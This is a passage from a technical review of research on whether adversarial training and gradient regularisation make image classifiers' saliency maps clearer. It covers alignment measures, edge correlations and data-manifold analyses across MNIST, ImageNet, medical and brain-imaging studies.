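The gradient-regularised network did best on every measure, but the evidence is weak. It made unreasonable mistakes less often than the ordinary network, with p-values of 0.07 on MNIST and 0.08 on SVHN, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the participant could see no digit, so an attack that made the digit unrecognisable improved the network's score. The pilot did not include adversarial training, and no participant judged a saliency map. At most, it suggests that the changes needed to fool a regularised network look more like real changes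 from one digit to another.

In the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) repeated these results and called for a larger study with people that would include adversarial training. Ross also tested a penalty on the absolute derivatives for CIFAR-10. The gradients looked different from those of an ordinary network, but they were not significantly sparser than with the squared penalty. The result is surprising because adversarial training with a per-pixel budget applies nearly the same penalty and gives sparse gradients. But it fits Gong and colleagues' finding that adding a penalty directly to the loss left the maps unstructured.

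### Adversarially trained networks on photographs

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found a much larger effect of adversarial training in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as dog and bird. They trained against projected gradient descent from a random starting point, using both per-pixel and Euclidean limits on the perturbation. The per-pixel limits were 0.3 for MNIST, 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

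On all three datasets, the loss gradients of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. For MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues coloured positive and negative derivatives differently. For the photographs, they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest. They did not average or otherwise smooth the gradients, so the structure was in the gradients themselves. They called these experiments "only exploratory" and did not measure how closely the gradients matched the features people notice.

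They then followed the gradient much further than the perturbation limit used in training, looking for the image with the highest loss. Images altered to fool a robust network often looked like members of another class, while those altered to fool an ordinary network looked like the original photograph with noise on top.

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people do not notice small changes to pixels, so a network that also ignores them comes closer to human vision. They also built a toy model to show how this could change a saliency map. One feature agrees with the label (+1 or −1) 95 per cent of the time. Each of d other features equals η times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, each weak feature alone is right about 52 per cent of the time, but their average is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can move every feature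 by 0.08 can turn that average against the label. Adversarial training therefore produces a linear classifier that relies on the one strong feature and is right 95 per cent of the time.

The gradient map of a linear classifier shows its weights. In this example, the map would be spread faintly over thousands of weak features after ordinary training and would be one bright point after adversarial training. Each map would be accurate for its own classifier. The second is cleaner because its classifier no longer uses some useful information, not because we have learned more about the original classifier. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in linear classifiers trained to separate handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain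 strength.

### Why the findings on adversarial training differ

Ross and Doshi-Velez thought adversarial training barely improved the maps, while Tsipras and colleagues thought it transformed them. They may have disagreed partly because Ross and Doshi-Velez compared adversarial training with gradient regularisation, which Tsipras and colleagues did not test, and because the two groups displayed different gradients.

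The attack used in training may matter more, though this is a conjecture. Ross and Doshi-Velez used the single-step fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 and averaged the loss on altered images with the loss on ordinary ones. A network can learn to resist one step of fixed length without becoming flatter. Suppose that the loss at a distance t along the attack direction exceeds the loss at the original image by

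A sin(πt/0.3)

At t = 0.3, where the single step lands, the loss is the same as at the original image, so training has nothing to correct. But the slope at the original image is about 10.5A, and halfway along the step the loss is higher by A. An attack that takes several smaller steps would find this peak, and training against that attack would flatten the loss.

Two results fit this explanation. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported that their adversarially trained network had input gradients about as large as the ordinary network's. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that single-step training can give no protection against a multi-step attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a network trained with their larger single-step budget classified only 0.01 per cent of images correctly under such an attack, the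 same as an ordinary network. Multi-step training with the same nominal budget gave 14.25 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, however, their single-step training gave 34.3 per cent under attack, compared with 44.8 per cent for multi-step training, so a single step does not always fail. The Tiny ImageNet network that gained no robustness still did better than an ordinary network on photographs with altered textures, so single-step training can change what a network responds to without making it robust. A direct test would be to train the networks of Ross and Doshi-Velez with each attack and compare the maps.

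### Images made by following the gradient

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) built on the altered images of Tsipras and colleagues to generate pictures. The method starts from a blurry random image that matches the average and spread of a class, then changes its pixels step by step to raise the score of that class. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, this gave recognisable pictures of many ImageNet classes. The same procedure filled in missing regions, sharpened small photographs and turned sketches into realistic images.

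The classifier was only 45 per cent accurate on ImageNet, so good-looking gradients do not require an accurate model. Its pictures had an Inception Score of 259, higher than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that their pictures were in effect adversarial images, which often mislead other classifiers too. The pictures did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones, scoring 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better).

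Adversarial training does not ensure that a network relies on the object in an image. Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, limiting how much the attack could change each pixel. The task was so simple that the classifier could rely on the background, and following its gradient did not turn horses into convincing zebras.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, obtained similar pictures without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which runs a network f on many noisy copies of an image and averages the outputs:

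f̂(x) = average of f(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

If f gives probabilities, each averaged probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ after a fixed rescaling, so more noise guarantees a smoother classifier. Kaur and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, set σ = 0.5 and changed images along the gradient of a target class for 300 steps. The images took on features of that class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. With an ordinary network, they only became grainier. Using σ = 1 tended to produce one coherent object, while σ = 0.25 produced features of the object scattered around the picture. Some results were still odd, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes.

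At each step, Kaur and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does. Here, though, the classifier itself is the blurrier function that the average describes. Their experiment does not separate the effects of averaging and training on noisy images, because the ordinary network had neither. Gong and colleagues got fairly poor maps from noise training alone, which suggests that the averaging matters.

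This work supports the view that the effect comes from robustness in general, not only from adversarial training. It is weaker evidence about saliency maps, which show one gradient at one image. Over 300 steps, the part of the gradient that keeps the same direction grows 300-fold, while independent noise grows only about 17-fold (the square root of 300), so the steps together can produce a clear picture even if each gradient looks noisy. But the same process didn't produce clear pictures from ordinary networks, so the gradients of the robust ones must contain a more consistent signal.

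*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. The images were better than those made with an ordinary classifier. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a classifier trained with a small adversarial budget, which keeps its accuracy high, and reports that the classifier's gradients become more structured as the budget grows.

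### From texture to shape

If smoother training changes the maps by changing the network, the network should also behave differently on suitable test images. Zhang and Zhu tested this with 18-layer convolutional networks. The maps from adversarially trained networks highlighted fewer pixels, mainly along the contours of objects, and were less noisy than those from ordinary networks. The difference remained when they pushed the pixels of a photograph close to pure black and white, or replaced its textures with those of a painting. Most of their maps used SmoothGrad with 100 noisy copies, but they report that plain gradients led to the same conclusion.

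They then measured accuracy on the repainted photographs, which keep the overall shapes but lose most of the original texture. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on normal photographs, so they included as a control an undertrained ordinary network with similarly low accuracy. The stylised columns include only photographs that the network had classified correctly before they were repainted.

| Network | Caltech-256 (%) | Stylised Caltech-256 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) | Stylised Tiny ImageNet (%) |
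|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 17 | 72 | 7 |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69 | 10 | 60 | 7 |
| Multi-step, smallest per-pixel budget | 79 | 22 | 69 | 18 |
| Multi-step, largest per-pixel budget | 66 | 20 | 54 | 19 |
| Single-step, larger budget | 71 | 21 | 66 | 15 |

Adversarial training more than doubled accuracy on stylised Tiny ImageNet, and the control shows that poorer accuracy on normal photographs was not the cause. The gain on Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs, was only a few points. The networks rely less on texture, but they have not learned to recognise shapes as people do, since every network still failed on most stylised images. The shift away from texture does not require much robustness, because the network trained with the smallest budget got nearly all of the benefit even though it was right only 0.18 per cent of the time under attack on Tiny ImageNet.

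These results make the contour-like maps more credible, because the networks' predictions changed in the direction expected from the maps. But contours in a map don't necessarily mean that the network represents the whole shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that the hidden neurons of robust networks mostly detected low-level features and were not strongly biased toward either shape or texture.

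### Skin lesions, brain scans and newer networks

A doctor may need to see fine changes in texture or colour, so a preference for contours could be a disadvantage in medicine. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, studied this with 2,400 training images of three kinds of skin lesion, including melanoma. They started from an 18-layer network pre-trained on ImageNet and used a Euclidean budget. Judging by eye, they found that adversarial training gave sharper maps that mostly highlighted the lesion. With integrated gradients, the maps also highlighted colour variation, a common sign of melanoma.

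However, the maps varied a great deal. Some highlighted hairs or dark regions, and others remained noisy. Networks that differed only in their random seed gave noticeably different maps. The maps also changed with the budget. For one image, the map highlighted mostly hairs at ε = 1 and moved to the lesion as ε increased, but at ε = 8 or more the maps became very noisy. Margeloiu and colleagues proposed that each image might have its own best budget. But each budget produces a different network, so choosing the clearest map for each image would mean choosing which network to explain by how its explanation looks.

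Margeloiu and colleagues also tried occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls. For several of the robust networks, these maps did not mark the lesion coherently, although the gradient maps often looked good. In a final experiment, they kept the early layers of a robust network fixed and retrained the later ones in the ordinary way. This raised accuracy by about 3 points and made the maps less noisy. They therefore hypothesize that the cleaner maps depend mostly on the early layers.

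A brain-imaging study provides stronger evidence because it measured the maps' accuracy. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (*Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, 2023) trained networks to identify from a brain scan the kind of task a person was doing, such as a language or a gambling task. They first made artificial scans in which they knew which regions distinguished the classes. For each class, the correct map was the activity typical of that class minus the average over all classes. They then calculated each saliency map's correlation with the correct one.

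All the networks classified the artificial scans perfectly, but their maps differed widely in quality. Adversarial training generally improved the maps. When every artificial brain had its active regions in the same places, though, a simple method that compares each scan with the class averages did best.

McClure and colleagues used real scans from 965 people in the Human Connectome Project, covering seven tasks. They estimated the correct map for each person and task by subtracting the person's average activity over all tasks from their activity in that task. The adversarially trained convolutional network's maps correlated significantly better with these estimates than those of any alternative, including SmoothGrad, training with random noise and linear models. The network was also the best at showing what would have to change for a scan to look like a different task. Its accuracy was 98.1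 per cent, not significantly different from the ordinary network's 98.4 per cent.

The estimated maps show where the tasks differ in the data, but a network can classify scans well using only some of those regions. A high correlation with the estimated maps therefore means that a saliency map finds informative regions, but doesn't prove that it is faithful to the network.

The experiments from 2017 to 2020 on digits, photographs and skin lesions used convolutional networks, whose sliding filters may themselves encourage maps that follow local edges. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how much each patch should draw on the others, and image-text models learn to match pictures with captions. We can't assume that smoother training changes the maps of transformers or image-text models in the same way.

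### What inspection by eye cannot show

Seeing an object in a map does not tell us why it is there. A simple edge detector would also outline a dog, although it cannot recognize one. McClure and colleagues cite earlier tests in which some saliency methods gave similar maps for a trained network and one with random weights, so a convincing picture can come largely from the input image. The choice of examples also matters. Margeloiu and colleagues showed maps only for lesions that the network had classified correctly.

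Researchers have since added an alignment measure and other people's ratings to their own impressions, but both compare the map with something outside the network. Such comparisons can mislead, as with the classifier that recognised cars by the highway. If a skin-lesion network does use hairs, the map that highlights them is accurate, and it is the one a doctor most needs to see. To find out whether the network uses them, researchers would have to remove the hairs from the image and check whether the diagnosis changes.

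## Resemblance between the map and the image

When people call a robust network's saliency map clearer, they usually mean that they can see the photographed object in it. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) introduced alignment, a number that measures how closely the map matches the image. They proved that alignment equals robustness for the simplest classifiers, then tested how far the connection holds in deep networks.

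### Alignment and the distance to the decision boundary

Let M be the saliency map, the gradient of the predicted class's score, and let x·M be the inner product of image and map, which multiplies them pixel by pixel and adds up the results. The alignment is

α(x) = |x·M| / ‖M‖

Dividing by the length of the map makes alignment independent of the gradient's overall size. Alignment equals ‖x‖ × |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the image x and the map. It is zero when the two are at right angles and reaches its maximum, ‖x‖, when the map is a multiple of the image.

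Etmann and colleagues measured robustness as the Euclidean length of the smallest change to the image that alters the prediction. This is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, and it does not depend on whether the prediction is correct.

Suppose that a classifier computes w·x and chooses between two classes by its sign. A change e can alter the prediction only if w·e cancels w·x, so |w·e| must be at least |w·x|. But an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so |w·e| ≤ ‖w‖‖e‖. It follows that

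‖e‖ ≥ |w·x| / ‖w‖

The change e = −(w·x)w/‖w‖² reaches the boundary and has exactly this length, so the right-hand side is the distance to the boundary. It is also the alignment, since the gradient of w·x is w.

For example, take the two-pixel image (3, 4) and the weights (4, 3). The inner product is 24 and the weights have length 5, so the distance and the alignment are both 24/5 = 4.8. With the weights (5, 0), both are 15/5 = 3. The first weights give larger values because their direction is closer to that of the image. No weights could give more than 5, the length of the image.

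Adding a constant to the score breaks the equality. If the first classifier computes 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 10, the score falls from 24 to 14 and the distance falls to 2.8. The gradient does not change, so the alignment stays at 4.8. In general, a constant b makes the distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖, which differs from the alignment by at most |b|/‖w‖, or 2 in this example.

A linear classifier has the same map for every image, so its map cannot show a dog for one image and a car for another. The proof explains why robustness and alignment rise together, but not why a network's map should change to resemble each new image.

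### ReLU networks and the error terms

The proof extends to ReLU networks without biases, which are the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. In such a network, doubling the pixel values doubles every score. Any function f with this scaling property satisfies f(x) = x·∇f(x), as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also notes. With biases, each score has a second part:

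S_c(x) = x·M_c(x) + β_c(x)

Here β_c is the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to it. For instance, ReLU(2x − 1) at x = 3 has the value 5 and the slope 2, so x·M is 6 and β is −1. The value of β stays constant within each linear piece of the network and jumps between pieces.

With many classes, the nearest boundary separates the predicted class i from some rival class j. Let D = M_i − M_j be the gradient of the difference between their scores, and let β = β_i − β_j. If the network were linear around x, the distance to the boundary would be

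r(x) = (S_i(x) − S_j(x)) / ‖D‖ = |x·D + β| / ‖D‖

where j is the class that makes this smallest. Etmann and colleagues bounded this linearised robustness as follows, writing M̂ and D̂ for M and D divided by their lengths:

r(x) ≤ α(x) + ‖x‖ × ‖D̂ − M̂‖ + |β| / ‖D‖

The last term comes from the biases and has the same role as the 2 in the example. The middle term arises because the saliency map shows the gradient of one score, while the boundary depends on the difference between two scores. If M and D are 60 degrees apart, the middle term equals ‖x‖, the largest possible alignment, and the bound gives almost no information. This can happen without any change in the classifier's behaviour, because adding the same function to every class score, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's argument, changes M but not D. Computing alignment from D avoids the problem.

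The same steps work in reverse, so α(x) and r(x) differ by at most the sum of the two error terms. Moving the image a short way along D, to x + βD/‖D‖², removes the bias term and gives a second bound. In the two-pixel example, this moves (3, 4) to (1.4, 2.8), where the alignment is exactly 2.8. In a deep network the gradient may change along the way, which introduces a new error, but this error is small if the gradient changes slowly. Low curvature therefore strengthens the connection between robustness and alignment.

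Removing the biases altogether lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) trained a ResNet-50 without them on ImageNet, and its top-five accuracy was 91.12 per cent, compared with 92.56 per cent for the usual version. In such a network, linearised robustness is exactly the alignment computed from D. But if alignment is just another way to write robustness, a rise in alignment after robust training is not independent evidence that the map has become more meaningful.

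### Experiments on digits and photographs

Etmann and colleagues used gradient regularisation with the squared penalty to compare networks of different robustness. They trained 16 small convolutional networks on MNIST, with λ from 10 to 180,000, and fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with λ from 10⁴ to 10⁷. For each network, they estimated the distance to the boundary by running three attacks on 1,000 validation images, and computed the linearised robustness. The linearised values correlated closely with the distances found by the strongest attack, even though the networks are not linear over such distances.

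Across the ImageNet networks, median alignment rose with median robustness, apparently faster than in proportion. Across the MNIST networks, it rose at first but then levelled off. Within a single MNIST network, images further from the decision boundary had higher alignment, but within a single ImageNet network, robustness and alignment had no visible correlation across images at any strength of the penalty. So for photographs, one cannot infer from a well-aligned map that the prediction for that image is robust.

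Etmann and colleagues explain these patterns by how close each network is to their linear example. They compared the size of x·D with that of the whole score difference, x·D + β. On ImageNet, the median size of x·D was about 40 per cent of the median size of the score difference in the least regularised networks and almost 100 per cent in the most regularised. They conjecture that the penalty makes these networks more linear, so that alignment rises both because robustness rises and because the two become more closely connected. The MNIST networks started close to the linear example, with a ratio near 1. Once the median linearised robustness passed about 2.4, the ratio fell below 0.5, and alignment levelled off at about the same point. This is probably because a strong penalty leaves the gradients too small to separate the classes, so the score difference depends more on the biases.

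The comparison is good evidence about the bias term but weaker evidence about linearity, because a ReLU network without biases has a ratio of exactly 1 no matter how sharply its gradient changes from one linear piece to the next. Showing that the ImageNet networks became more linear would also require measuring how much their gradients change around each image.

Etmann and colleagues also point out that the rise on ImageNet may reflect only a wider spread of values. Without the absolute value, the median of x·M/‖M‖ was about zero, so for roughly half the images the map was closer to a photographic negative than to the picture. The median alignment therefore measures how widely the values scatter around zero. If five images have the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the median alignment is 1. Doubling all five values raises it to 2, although just as many maps are still closer to the negative than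 to the picture.

The values could spread out even if each map were only weakly related to its own picture. Photographs consist largely of broad light and dark areas. Within such an area, the positive and negative values of a grainy map mostly cancel, but those of a coarser map do not. For example, the four-pixel image (1, 1, −1, −1) has an alignment of 0 with the grainy map (1, −1, 1, −1) and of 1 with the coarser map (1, 1, 1, −1), even though the border in the coarser map is in the wrong place. Comparing each map with other photographs as well as its own would show how much of the alignment is specific to the picture.

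*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. The overlap was no greater than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly greater for the most robust ones. This suggests that even very robust networks share little of the broad structure of natural images, although the comparison did not test saliency maps.

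### What the alignment measure rewards

Alignment depends on how the pixels are encoded. Multiplying all pixel values by 255 multiplies both the alignment and the distance by 255. Shifting the values is a more serious problem because it changes only the alignment. If we subtract 4 from both pixels of the image (3, 4) and add 28 to the score to compensate, the weights (4, 3) give the same predictions, and the distance is still 4.8. But the image is now (−1, 0), and the alignment has dropped to 0.8.

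Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this kind of shift on MNIST. One of their networks took pixels from 0 to 1, and the other took pixels from −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases adjusted so that it made the same predictions. Their plain gradient maps were identical, but the maps that multiply the gradient by the image differed. Alignment adds up those products, so it can change too. Subtracting the average of each image and map would protect alignment from a uniform shift, but not from one that varies across the image.

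Pixels with the value zero contribute nothing to x·M, so they affect alignment only through the length of the map, as Etmann and colleagues note. On MNIST, the map's values on the black background therefore can't raise alignment, although the background can matter. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019) shows a map of a handwritten 3 that marks where extra strokes would turn it into a 6. Marking such places lowers the alignment. With the image (3, 0, 4), the map (3, 0, 4) has an alignment of 5, but the map (3, −5, 4), which also shows that brightening the middle pixel would count against the class, has an alignment of only about 3.5. If pixels range from −1 to 0 instead, the white strokes are zero, and the map's values on the digit itself can't raise alignment.

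Alignment is also higher for a map that copies the whole image than for one that copies only the object, and nothing in the proof distinguishes objects from backgrounds. Suppose the first two pixels of the image (3, 4, 3, 4) show a dog and the other two show the background. A map that copies all four pixels has an alignment of about 7.1, while one that copies only the dog has an alignment of 5. For a linear classifier without a constant, these are also the distances to the boundary, so a classifier that used both the dog and the background would be more robust than one that used only the dog.

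Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works backwards through a network, may be an example of such copying. It gives clearer pictures than the plain gradient. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argues that it does so by partly recovering the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

Etmann and colleagues warned against equating alignment with interpretability, but they expected interpretability to increase with alignment in the parts of an image that identify the class. Their measure covers the whole image, not just those parts. Later work sometimes credits them with more than they showed. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites their paper, among others, for the claim that adversarially trained networks produce maps that follow the structure people find salient.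 Etmann and colleagues used gradient regularisation rather than adversarial training, and they compared the maps with pixel values, not people's judgements.

### Edges in a vision transformer

Comparing the map with the edges in the picture avoids some of these problems, because adding a constant to every pixel does not move an edge. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) made this comparison for ImageNet classifiers in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They used a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, so their results also help show whether smoother training changes maps outside convolutional networks.

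For gradient regularisation, they penalised ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss, at unaltered images. To measure edge strength, they computed how fast the brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, then added the squares of the two values. They correlated the logarithms of edge strength and the saliency map within each of 10,000 validation images. The table gives each network's average correlation and its accuracy under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The final row is for a network trained to make its gradients follow edges.

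| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Correlation of map with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | −0.45 |
| Gradient regularisation | 77.8 | 51.6 | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 56.2 | +0.56 |
| Edge regularisation | 76.8 | 35.0 | +0.61 |

The regularised gradients concentrate on edges to the same extent as those of the adversarially trained network. Their correlation with edge strength is 0.56, so edge strength accounts for only about 31% (0.56 squared) of the variation in the map. The ordinary network's map may look like random noise, but its correlation with edge strength is negative, because its larger derivatives tend to fall in the flat parts of the picture. Smoother training therefore moves the sensitivity from flat regions to edges.

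Gradient regularisation worked this well only with smooth activation functions. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 using ReLU reached 16.9 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 6.8 per cent under attack. The same network using GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, reached 60.3 and 30.0 per cent. Adversarial training worked about equally well with either function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to jumps in the ReLU network's gradient. Some earlier researchers had worried about these jumps but had not tested how much they mattered. The result supports Gong and colleagues' explanation that their direct penalty produced unstructured maps because such a loss is hard to optimise.

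### Training for resemblance

If resemblance and robustness are connected, training a network to have picture-like gradients might make it robust. Etmann and colleagues suggested a penalty for this purpose:

λ(‖x‖²‖M‖² − (x·M)²)

It is zero when the map is a multiple of the image. But a network can also lower it by shrinking the gradient, so they warned that any gain in robustness might come from the smaller gradient rather than better alignment. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) uses their bound to motivate another training method.

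Noack and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They trained networks to have small gradients that pointed in the same direction as a target map for each image. The targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks were 46.6 per cent accurate under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255. When they shuffled the pixels of each target map, accuracy under attack fell to 29.2 per cent, although accuracy on unaltered images was the same. So the layout of the gradient mattered as well as its size. However, targets from an ordinary network gave only 28.0 per cent, no better than the shuffled ones, even though SmoothGrad had made them cleaner. The useful targets may therefore have helped because they passed on what the robust network had learned, rather than because clear maps help in general.

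Other targets have had similar effects. In *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019) trained gradients to resemble natural images and improved robustness on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) also found that better-aligned gradients made networks more robust, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported that this benefit was small on Tiny ImageNet.

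Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' edge regularisation rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of a class score and the edge strengths, without directly penalising the size of the gradient. It gave about 60 per cent of the robustness of adversarial training (see table), which they take as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness.

In one failed attempt, they matched edges with the usual saliency map, which takes absolute values. The maps came to look like the images, but the network was not robust. Its derivatives flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the absolute values hid this. Matching edges with the signed gradient instead ruled out these flips, because edge strengths are never negative. The robustness may therefore have come partly from removing the sign flips rather than from following the edges. A saliency map can look very much like the photograph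 even when the gradient behind it is not smooth and the network is not robust.

### Edges and object features

Researchers have often treated clear edges in a saliency map as a sign that the network has found the right features. *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2018), for example, judges its gradient maps better than a baseline's partly because the edges of animals' heads and faces are clearer. The outline of a head is useful for recognizing an animal, but shadows, fences and blades of grass have edges too. In a photograph of a gazelle in long grass, the grass may well have the most edges, and a map that followed edge strength alone would highlight it.

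Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that their edge measure includes irrelevant objects, and believe that the correlations therefore understate how closely the maps follow the relevant edges. That would be true if the maps left out the irrelevant edges. But a map that marked all the edges in a picture, with some noise, could have the same correlation of 0.56 as a map that marked only the gazelle's. Edge regularisation makes it harder to assume that the maps mark only relevant edges. Its targets included every edge in the picture and no information about the class, yet the network still classified 76.8 per cent of images correctly. A good classifier can therefore have an edge-like map simply because it was trained to produce one.

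Maps of faces seem to show more specific features. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition network. With adversarially trained networks, the gradients used in these attacks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. People would use those parts to recognise someone, but those parts also contain most of the edges in a close-up of a face, so these pictures, too, fit both explanations.

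A better test would use cluttered photographs and compare the map's strength at the object's edges with its strength at equally sharp edges elsewhere. If the map shows features of the object, it should be stronger at the object's edges. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, it should also shift from the dog to the cat when we take the gradient of the cat score instead of the dog score, whereas a map that only followed edges would stay the same.

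## Why robust gradients follow the structure of the data

An image classifier can be sensitive to changes that never occur in real photographs, and ordinary training does little to prevent this. One explanation for the clearer maps is that training for smoother gradients removes this sensitivity. The remaining gradient then points along changes that turn one realistic image into another, which people can recognise.

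### A pixel that never varies

Suppose every training image has two pixels and the second is always black, so x₂ = 0. Linear classifiers with weights (1, 5) and (1, 0) both give each image the score x₁, so they fit the data equally well. But a linear classifier's saliency map is its weights, and the map (1, 5) is brightest at a pixel that carries no information. The classifier with weights (1, 5) is also easier to fool, because a small change to the black pixel changes its score a lot. The image (2, 0) is only 2/√26 ≈ 0.39 from its decision boundary, compared with 2 for the classifier with weights (1, 0). The sum of the squared weights is 26 for (1, 5) and 1 for (1, 0), so a penalty on this sum selects (1, 0).

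Without a penalty, nothing corrects the useless weight. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the pixel it multiplies, so w₂ keeps whatever random value it started with. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved something similar for networks with two layers, assuming that training changes only the first. Let d be the number of pixels, ℓ the number of independent directions in which the data never vary, and k the number of the m neurons that are active for a given image. With high probability, the part of the gradient in those ℓ directions has a length of at least

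√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the neurons are active and the data never vary in 90 per cent of the directions, this value is about 0.47. Melamed and colleagues also showed that starting from smaller random weights, or penalising squared weights, can make the network more robust in these directions. Some of the graininess in an ordinary saliency map may therefore be left over from the random initial weights.

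Photographs only roughly fit this picture. In CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, 216 directions hold 95 per cent of the variance. Researchers usually imagine a curved data manifold instead, the thin set of realistic images within the space of all possible pixel arrays. At each image, the small changes that keep it realistic form the tangent space. For a handwritten digit, these might include thickening or tilting a stroke, but not adding scattered grey specks. The gradient g then splits into a part in the tangent space and a part perpendicular to it:

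g = g_on + g_off, with ‖g‖² = ‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²

For the weights (1, 5), g_on is (1, 0) and g_off is (0, 5).

### How close robust gradients come to the manifold

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) ran an early test in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. To estimate the manifold, they trained a generative model that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from that code. The rebuilt image should be realistic, so its distance from the original indicates how far the original is from the manifold. They then attacked each network with changes of the same Euclidean length. On all three datasets, the altered images stayed closer to the manifold when the network was adversarially trained, and closer still when its training budget was larger.

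Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training confines the gradient to the manifold. However, each attack took 40 steps and moved the image far, so the test, like image synthesis, gives only weak evidence about a single saliency map.

They conjectured that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts towards directions in which the data hardly vary, as it does with the weights (1, 5), and that adversarial training removes the tilt. In a two-pixel example with two narrow clouds of points, the boundary tilted after ordinary training. Adversarial training straightened it more when the attack was stronger.

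A realistic-looking gradient might still misrepresent the network, so Kim and colleagues also took the pixels that each CIFAR-10 map ranked highest, replaced them with a constant, and retrained a network on the altered images. Removing the pixels chosen by maps from networks trained against stronger attacks generally reduced accuracy more. But the accuracy of the networks that produced the maps fell almost steadily as the maps improved.

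In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured the fraction of individual gradients that lies in the tangent space of the data manifold, ‖g_on‖/‖g‖. They used a generative model to make 1,024-pixel digits on a ten-dimensional manifold, so they could calculate the tangent space at every image. A random direction scores about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1. The ordinary network averaged 0.31 and the adversarially trained one 0.68. During ordinary training, the fraction rose quickly from the random level, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, a fall that adversarial training avoided.

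This is clear evidence that adversarial training moves the gradient towards the manifold, but the lengths of the gradient's components only add up once they are squared. Squaring the averages suggests that about 10 per cent of the ordinary network's squared gradient was on the manifold, compared with about 46 per cent for the robust network. So even in this simple case, roughly half of the robust gradient pointed away from realistic images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, which builds on this line of work, describes such gradients as lying approximately in the tangent space, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

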